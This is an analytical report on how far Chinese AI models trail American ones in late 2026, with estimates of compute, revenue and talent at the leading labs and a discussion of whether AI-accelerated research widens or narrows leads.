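Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model to date, and it ranked first on Arena for front-end code. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The Chamber's headline put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

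The gap comes to a few weeks only if it is measured from the release of models that K3 did not match. K3 scored below Anthropic's Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, but beat GPT-5.5, which was 12 weeks old. Its lag was therefore between five and 12 weeks even on Artificial Analysis, the ranking that suited it best. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged the model to be at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six. He noted that Moonshot reported all its scores at maximum effort, and he expected K3 to do less well in practice than on benchmarks.

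Axios qualified its headline by noting that Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger model) and that newer American models were on the way.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the launch, covers only hacking. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so in 20 of 41 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, although K3 completed the attack in one of ten tries.

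These results show that K3 trailed clearly in hacking, although its overall hacking score rests on a single benchmark. They can't settle the argument about general ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests why K3 might do worse at hacking than at other tasks. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset that Moonshot built from Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers.

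K3 lost its high ranking at about the time American companies released their next models. At the start of September, it was about four and a half months behind Fable 5 on Epoch's index. By the middle of the month, it had fallen to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

The difference may not matter for everyday work. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test by Bloomberg Businessweek and the evaluation company Vals AI, in which seven models each built an online coffee shop from the same instructions. Most of the sites worked fully. K3 cost $11.91 and Fable 5 cost $48.99, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost only $4.35, so Chinese models were not the only ones with a price advantage.

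### Measurements from the autumn of 2026

In September the software organisation Mozilla estimated that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By 27 November Tom's Hardware was reporting a larger gap. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's model from August, was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It also reports an 18-point gap on Artificial Analysis's index between Fable 5.2 and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro.

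The same article suggests a gap of up to nine months, but this is a projection based on tighter chip rules and new defences against distillation, not a measurement. The 18-point gap is harder to dismiss, but Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, and its points can't easily be converted into months.

| Date | Who measured | What they compared | China's shortfall |
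|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Best models on its index | 7 months on average |
| 2026 | Stanford | Best models on Arena | 2.7% |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, four fields | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Kimi K3 on its index | About 4.5 months |
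| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open-weight models | About 4 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on LiveBench | 3% |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the lag in months agree more closely than the headlines did. The lag probably shrank to four or five months in the summer, when GLM-5.2 and K3 came out, and grew again when American companies released their autumn models.

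These figures all compare released models, which probably understates the American lead. Z.ai likely releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to the lag, a personal estimate that would bring it to eight or nine months. Some upward adjustment is hard to dispute, since Anthropic alone has disclosed three models it had not released.

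### Open-weight models and the national gap

Epoch also measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whatever country they come from. The average lag was four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. People sometimes mistakenly quote the four-month figure as China's lag behind the United States.

During the period Epoch's data covers, the gap between open-weight and closed models was nearly the same as the gap between China and the United States. The leading Chinese models are almost all open-weight, the leading American ones are closed, and the strongest open-weight model in the data was China's Kimi K2.6. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored lower, so including closed Chinese models would hardly have changed the result.

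Epoch's four-month estimate comes mainly from a generous rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. The model only had to beat the older closed model in at least 5% of random resamplings of the data, meaning the closed model was not significantly better. When Epoch instead required a higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap was eight points (90% interval 7 to 11), or nearly seven months at the usual pace of 14 points a year.

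China's lag and the lag of open-weight models could diverge. Alibaba has kept its Qwen4-Max closed, and if a closed model became China's best, the country would be closer to the frontier than open-weight models are. American companies could also release stronger open-weight models, which would shorten the open-weight lag without any progress in China. One American company has already matched a Chinese rival among smaller models, but China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model in late November.

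### Why China is behind

American companies have far more computing power, which is probably the main reason for their lead. The table gives recent unofficial estimates, most of them from *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, and Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

| Input | United States | China | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power at the top labs | About 16 times China's | Includes chips rented abroad | United States |
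| AI computing power produced | About 50 times China's | Relies on stockpiled and foreign memory | United States |
| Electricity generated | About half of China's | About twice the American total | China |
| Top researchers by first degree | Less than half | More than half | China |
| Pay at leading labs | About eight times China's | About an eighth of American pay | United States |
| AI revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic lead | Six leading firms earn about 10% of those two companies' total | United States |

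Export controls have limited China's ability to make advanced AI chips. The American and Dutch governments have kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019, and since December 2024 American rules have also barred sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. China makes too little of this memory. Huawei, its leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. The rest used stockpiled or smuggled memory, or slower substitutes.

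The controls have several gaps. In January 2026 Washington approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, though Beijing told its companies to hold off on buying them. Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the legal limits. One smuggling network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million in chips, in some cases after replacing the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand.

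Renting is the main way Chinese companies get around American limits on chip exports, and American rules allowed it. Tencent has a deal to use top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. Most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

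Enforcement has an effect. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. The Commerce Department has since tightened the rules on renting. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai has delayed releases because it lacks advanced chips.

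RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains why good Chinese models don't prove that chip export controls have failed. Controls can affect a whole industry more easily than a single training run. A company can gather enough chips to train one strong model but still have too few to run many experiments at once or serve hundreds of millions of users.

**Domestic chips.** Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the workload. The Huawei chip also has half the memory, and that memory is about a fifth as fast. Lower prices narrow the gap somewhat. An older Huawei chip, the Ascend 910B, was a third as powerful as Nvidia's H100 but also cost a third as much, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The limits on machines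 and memory also restrict how many chips Huawei can make. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimated that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without sanctions.

**From chips to months.** The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has tried to work out how long a lead the American advantage in computing power should produce. ChinaTalk reports its estimate that 16 times the computing power is worth about 13 months. Since 16 is four doublings, each doubling is worth a little over three months:

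lag in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(ratio of computing power)

If tighter controls raised the ratio from 16 to 32, the lag would grow by only about three months, and it would shrink by the same amount if leaks cut the ratio to 8. Export controls can therefore change the lag, but only slowly.

The observed lag is about half of 13 months. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, which it estimates recovers about 6.5 months, as much as having four times as many chips would. The evidence for this figure is scarce, and much of it comes from experiments with one model, DeepSeek's R1, so the close match with Epoch's seven months may be partly luck. Distillation is also not the only reason the lag is shorter. Chan argued in written testimony to a US House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese labs have made genuine innovations. Followers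 also save money by copying methods that others have proved and by buying training data after its price has dropped.

Electricity is China's clearest advantage, but Qian thinks it matters little for now. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's power, and with about four times as many people, the country generates less per person than the United States. Cheap electricity makes it easier to run large numbers of inefficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. It would matter more if Chinese factories began to produce enough of them.

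**Researchers and publications.** China trains a large share of the world's AI researchers. Chan cites data in which Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Many of them work in America, so this count is weak evidence of which country benefits. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year.

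Some prominent people have returned to China, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. But DeepSeek had only about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and researchers in China have less freedom to try out ideas because chips are scarce. On present evidence, the United States has the advantage in talent at the leading labs, while China has the advantage in the supply of new graduates.

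**State policy.** Some observers call China's strategy "fast follow". Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then, it plans to accept a lag in models, keep that lag to a year or two by obtaining American chips and technology, and try to win on applications. The measured lag has been shorter than that. Beijing's instruction to hold off on the H200 is consistent with this strategy, since it reduces the computing power available to Chinese labs now but gives Huawei a protected market.

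American policy has been inconsistent. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", yet it approved the H200 chip sales that would have helped China most directly. It may also ban Chinese models in the United States, according to El Financiero. Chinese developers would lose some American customers under a ban, but it would do little to slow the training of their next models.

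## Who has the computing power, the money and the researchers

American companies' advantage in computing power probably explains most of their lead over China. Computing power is less useful for predicting which American company will lead, partly because the companies that own the most chips often rent them to others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent from cloud companies, some of which build rival models.

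### Owning chips and using them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most, with roughly five million H100-equivalents, or about a quarter of the world total. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, measured by its peak speed on low-precision arithmetic. About three-quarters of Google's total came from TPUs, the AI chips Google designs.

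Google's AI lab, DeepMind, gets only part of Google's computing power, because Google also rents chips to outside customers and uses them for search and advertising. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that 69% of Google's chips, or 3.42 million H100-equivalents, were running at the end of 2025. Google has said about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch assumes that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which comes to 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents. The 35% and 57% figures are largely guesswork, and DeepMind's true share could be anywhere from 32% to 67%.

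Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, gives estimates for five American labs in December 2025.

| Lab | Compute used, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
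| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Either OpenAI or DeepMind could have had the most compute, since their estimated ranges overlap so much. All five labs together probably used less than half of the AI compute running worldwide.

Epoch based its OpenAI estimate on the company's disclosed data centre power, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It converted the power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling each year. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million, close to the first estimate. SpaceXAI's range is the narrowest because most of its chips are in two well-documented data centres in Memphis. Meta's is wide because nobody outside the company knows how many of its chips are used to choose posts and advertisements for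 Facebook and Instagram. Epoch assigned about half of Meta's chips to the company's AI lab.

The estimate that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts comes from a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, described Anthropic's capacity to its own investors, so it deserves some suspicion. It also looks high given Anthropic's spending. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% of what OpenAI spent, yet according to the memo it had roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip. Physical evidence supports the 1.4-gigawatt figure. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic also rented chips elsewhere from Amazon and Google.

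### What the labs bought in 2026

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's contracts are better documented because the company had to describe them in the S-1, the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the contracts.

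| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs | About $161 billion, on five-year leases | No, except on default |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion, to 2033 | No, except for a serious breach by Google |
| Google and other TPU providers | TPUs | $125 to $150 billion (estimate), delivered 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
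| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion, to 2036 | No, except for a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion, to 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion, into 2033 | Only in limited cases |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion, into 2034 | Partly |
| AMD | AMD | More than $20 billion, from 2027 | No, except for a serious breach by AMD |

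These add up to between $782 billion and $807 billion, but the total mixes guaranteed minimums, maximums and estimates. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a September Reuters report carried by CNA, put the sum at $518 billion or more, of which Anthropic must pay about 80% whether or not it uses the chips. Reuters used an earlier draft of the prospectus, from before some of the contracts had grown.

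The SpaceXAI contract matters most in the short run. It should cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, once the full capacity arrives, which is expected in December 2026 according to the prospectus. Anthropic's entire compute bill for the second quarter was $5.6 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. SpaceXAI is a competitor, and from early 2027 it can cancel this contract, Anthropic's largest new source of compute, on 90 days' notice.

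Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have five to six gigawatts each by the end of 2026. If they are right, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic has largely disappeared. The December 2025 ranking is a year out of date, but nobody has published a comparable one since.

### Does compute predict model quality?

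The table compares Epoch's ranking of the labs by compute with a judgement of model quality from January 2026, to show how well the two orders agree.

| Lab | Rank by compute | Rank by quality | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Google | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. With *n* labs and differences *d*, the formula is

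1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/120, or 0.5. Five labs are too few to rule out chance. Of the 120 possible orders of the labs, 27 agree with the compute ranking at least this well, so a random order would give a correlation of 0.5 or more about 22% of the time.

The correlation also depends on how quality is measured. It is 0.6 with Epoch's capability scores from September 2026. With Arena's text ranking from November, it is between −0.1 and 0.3, depending on whether OpenAI or SpaceXAI ranked higher, which is unclear because neither was in the top 15.

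Compute available for improving models may also be a better comparison than total compute. OpenAI serves far more people than Anthropic, and in 2025 it used about half of its compute to serve them, leaving roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents for research and training. Anthropic spent at least 66% of its compute budget on research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026. The same share of its end-of-2025 total would be about 0.8 million H100-equivalents. By this rough calculation, the two labs had nearly the same amount of compute for improving their models, which would make Anthropic's results less surprising.

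The five labs also all have a lot of compute, so comparing them doesn't help much in judging how a lab with far less would do. The best Chinese labs have about a sixteenth as much compute as the best American ones and are more than half a year behind. Compute probably determines which labs can compete at the frontier, while other factors determine how those labs rank.

### Better algorithms and more chips

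Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 help explain why a moderate advantage in compute doesn't determine who leads. Kaplan credited algorithms with most of the recent gains and gave examples of progress made without better pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same pretraining loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

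Anthropic's statement that most of the 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stress algorithms, since it had less compute than OpenAI and probably less than Google. However, co-founder Sam McCandlish used the same disclosure to argue for a lower regulatory threshold of 10^25 operations, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

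METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year.

That rate allows a rough conversion between chips and time. OpenAI had about 1.46 times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. At a sixfold improvement a year, algorithms make up a factor of 1.46 in about two and a half months:

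log(1.46) / log(6) ≈ 0.21 years

The conversion assumes that OpenAI put its whole advantage into training, so it probably overstates the benefit. A lab with slightly better methods could easily overcome even the estimated benefit.

This is compatible with Kaplan's view that research depends heavily on compute. Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 could in theory have carried out 10^26 operations in about 12 hours. Real training is several times less efficient, but a run of that size still uses only a small part of a year's compute. Labs use much of the rest for experiments to find better algorithms. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

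### Revenue, losses and access to capital

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and was $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

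These figures aren't directly comparable, because the two companies count sales through cloud partners such as Amazon and Microsoft differently. Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as revenue and records the partner's cut as an expense. OpenAI has counted only its own share, which before 2026 was 20% of sales through Microsoft. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue in September at about $70 billion if partners' sales count in full, as Anthropic counts them, and about $50 billion if they don't.

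Applying the same ratio to OpenAI's third quarter gives about $14 billion on Anthropic's method, which shrinks Anthropic's revenue lead from 68% to 20%. Growth may matter more than the remaining gap. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters, while OpenAI's annualised revenue barely changed between late September and late November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). OpenAI disputes this and says it is growing rapidly.

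The Next Web reported that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion in the same quarter, a margin of 11%. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, cites a forecast that OpenAI will burn up to $45 billion in cash this year, about 80% more than it had expected.

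Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Investors had lent Anthropic money through notes that convert into shares, and when the shares rose in value, the company had to record the notes' higher value as a loss. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the same half-year.

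Anthropic also spends little on serving its customers, which took only 27% of its compute spending in the first half of the year. After those costs it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After partners' fees and marketing as well, it kept 66 cents, up from 2 cents. Scarce compute may have helped these margins, since Anthropic says demand exceeded its supply, and a company short of capacity has little reason to cut prices.

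Anthropic's main financial risk is the computing power it has committed to buy. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute contracts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67 billion. It needs to keep growing quickly to pay for what it has ordered, and most of the contracts don't let it cancel if growth stops.

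Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it published its prospectus in October. In November it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, worth about $81 billion, in what the Associated Press called the biggest IPO ever. Altman has said OpenAI won't sell shares to the public this year, so for now it depends on private investors, lenders and its cloud partners.

Borrowing has become more expensive for some of those partners. Over the past three months, the extra interest investors demand for the risk of lending rose by 5.6 percentage points for CoreWeave and 1.8 for Oracle, according to Világgazdaság. OpenAI rents computing power from both, so their higher borrowing costs could raise its rents.

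Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising, which brings in more than $200 billion a year for Meta and a similar amount for Google. Google doesn't publish separate accounts for DeepMind. The nearest figure is the $16.8 billion that its parent, Alphabet, spent in 2025 on what it describes as mainly shared AI research and development. OpenAI's research and development cost about $19 billion that year. Google probably got more compute for its money, because it makes its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch roughly estimates that an hour of comparable compute costs DeepMind less than half what others pay to rent Nvidia chips.

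### Hiring and keeping researchers

Evidence on researchers is much weaker than evidence on chips or money. The labs don't publish comparable figures for how many they employ, how many leave or where they go. Press reports of individual moves are a poor substitute, because they cover well-known people and leave out the many who stay.

In 2025 Meta spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Mark Zuckerberg personally recruited leading researchers, offering enormous pay packages and "by far the greatest compute per researcher". But Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (May 2026) concluded that Meta's AI work suffered from dysfunction and changes of leadership, and saw no obvious reason to expect a leading general-purpose model from the company.

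That judgement now looks too harsh. By November, Meta's Muse Wonder ranked above every OpenAI and Anthropic model on Arena's text leaderboard, although in September Meta's best model was still fifth among the American companies on Epoch's index. Expensive hiring may therefore take a year or more to show results. But Meta was also giving its lab more chips, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new hires and how much from the extra computing power.

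Fortune (2026) expected Anthropic's share sale to make hundreds of employees millionaires, which may attract recruits but also lets experienced staff afford to leave. The company has been public for only two weeks, so it is too early to tell which effect will be larger. If McCandlish is right that AI will take over more algorithm research, the number of researchers will matter less over time, and compute will matter more.

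### Rivals that finance and supply each other

Almost every leading company has a financial interest in at least one of its competitors.

| Company | Stake in Anthropic | Rents compute to | Own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | Gemini |
| Amazon | Yes | Anthropic, OpenAI | Ergo and others |
| Microsoft | Yes | Anthropic, OpenAI | Has its own AI lab |
| SpaceX | None reported | Anthropic, Google | Grok |
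| Nvidia | Yes | Mainly sells chips | Not among the leading labs |

The sums are large enough to affect these companies' results. Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which quotes Amazon's quarterly report. SpaceX agreed in the spring to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That was roughly half of the compute SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025, although SpaceX is also expanding its second site. Google faces a similar choice, because DeepMind can't use the chips that Google rents to Anthropic.

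Anthropic's prospectus warns that Google, Amazon and Microsoft are its investors, suppliers and distributors as well as its competitors, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Anthropic has begun to lease chips directly and hire other firms to run the data centres. This reduces its dependence on cloud companies but not on Google's technology, because the largest lease, with Broadcom, is for Google's TPU chips.

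Because of these ties, investments in different companies overlap. If Anthropic beats Google to the best model, Google's shareholders still gain from Google's stake in Anthropic and from at least $114.5 billion in rent. An investor who holds both companies has spread the risk less than it appears, and a rise in Google's share price is not clear evidence that investors expect Gemini to win.

Forecasts for companies that share a chip supplier also tend to move together. If a forecaster gave Google and Anthropic a 30% chance each of having the best model, to use invented numbers, a serious fault in a new generation of TPUs might cut both to 20%. The chance that one of the two leads would then fall from 60% to 40%, and OpenAI, which uses mostly Nvidia chips, would probably gain. A shortage of Nvidia chips would hurt OpenAI and SpaceXAI more than Google, with Anthropic in between because it uses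 every major kind of chip.

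## Whether an early lead grows or shrinks

Betting on today's leader means assuming that its lead will last. One theory is that leads grow, because AI speeds up AI research and the first company to automate that research pulls away from the others. Another is that they shrink, because followers copy the leader's methods, hire its staff, train on its models' answers or steal the models. There is evidence for both, and which effect is stronger depends mainly on how much AI speeds up research.

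### A growing gap with a constant time lag

Suppose a leader is four months ahead when AI makes its research five times faster. In the four months the follower needs to reach the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 20 months at the old pace. The follower's research then becomes five times faster too, so it stays four months behind, but the gap in capability is now five times as wide. At the usual pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the lead would have grown from about five points to about 23.

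gap = speed-up × months the follower needs to reach the same point

Copying shortens the gap in months. The gap was four months at the start, and the table shows its size for several speed-ups, measured in months of progress at the old pace.

| Leader's speed-up | Follower needs 4 months | Copying cuts this to 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 20 | 10 |
| 1.9 times | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 1.4 times | 5.6 | 2.8 |
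| 1.2 times | 4.8 | 2.4 |

If the follower can halve the time it takes to catch up, the gap grows only if the leader more than doubles its speed. Halving that time would require followers to copy more than they do now, since their present pace already includes some copying. The table also assumes that the leader speeds up only once. If the leader keeps accelerating, the gap keeps widening, because it equals the progress the leader made in the previous four months.

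Leads between American companies are much shorter than four months. Anthropic was about 20 days ahead of OpenAI on Epoch's index in September. A fivefold speed-up would turn that lead into about 100 days of progress at the previous pace.

### What Anthropic has measured

*When AI builds itself* gives Anthropic's own figures up to May 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent in early 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had multiplied their output by four, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

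Claude does best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

Choosing what to do next is harder for models. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong path and asked Claude models for a better next step. A second copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the work, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. But when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

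METR's outside assessment in the autumn went further. The Indian Express reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

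In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that the Mythos models came from a much larger training run, and such runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump cuts the speed-up to about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that test scores were not METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

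METR's estimate also falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, and this is the most important number for predicting who will lead. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore have been catching up, and a company's lead grows only if it speeds up more than its rivals do.

### Why the best-equipped labs would gain most

A 12-fold gain in productivity seems hard to square with progress that is only twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how the two could fit. Capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms, and AI researchers speed up only the algorithms. If the two had contributed equally, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter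 equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, labour must grow ninefold to triple the rate of discovery. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that researchers are now about ten times faster. This guess is very uncertain and rests on a formula nobody has tested at such speeds.

Under the same formula, compute would protect a lead. If two labs had equally good AI researchers but one had 16 times the compute, that lab would make discoveries four times as fast. The difference would be larger if compute also limited how many AI researchers each lab could run. On this model, American labs could keep pulling away from Chinese ones even if both had the same AI.

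Work that AI can't yet do also limits the overall speedup. If AI made 90% of a project 50 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole project would be only about 8.5 times faster. Anthropic already has this problem, because its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

### Evidence that automation is still partial

OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily, which makes it harder for Anthropic to pull away. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that staff still credited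 people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The article also gives OpenAI's figure for recent progress on its internal version of Epoch's index, 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than Epoch's figure of 14, close to the smallest speed-up in the table.

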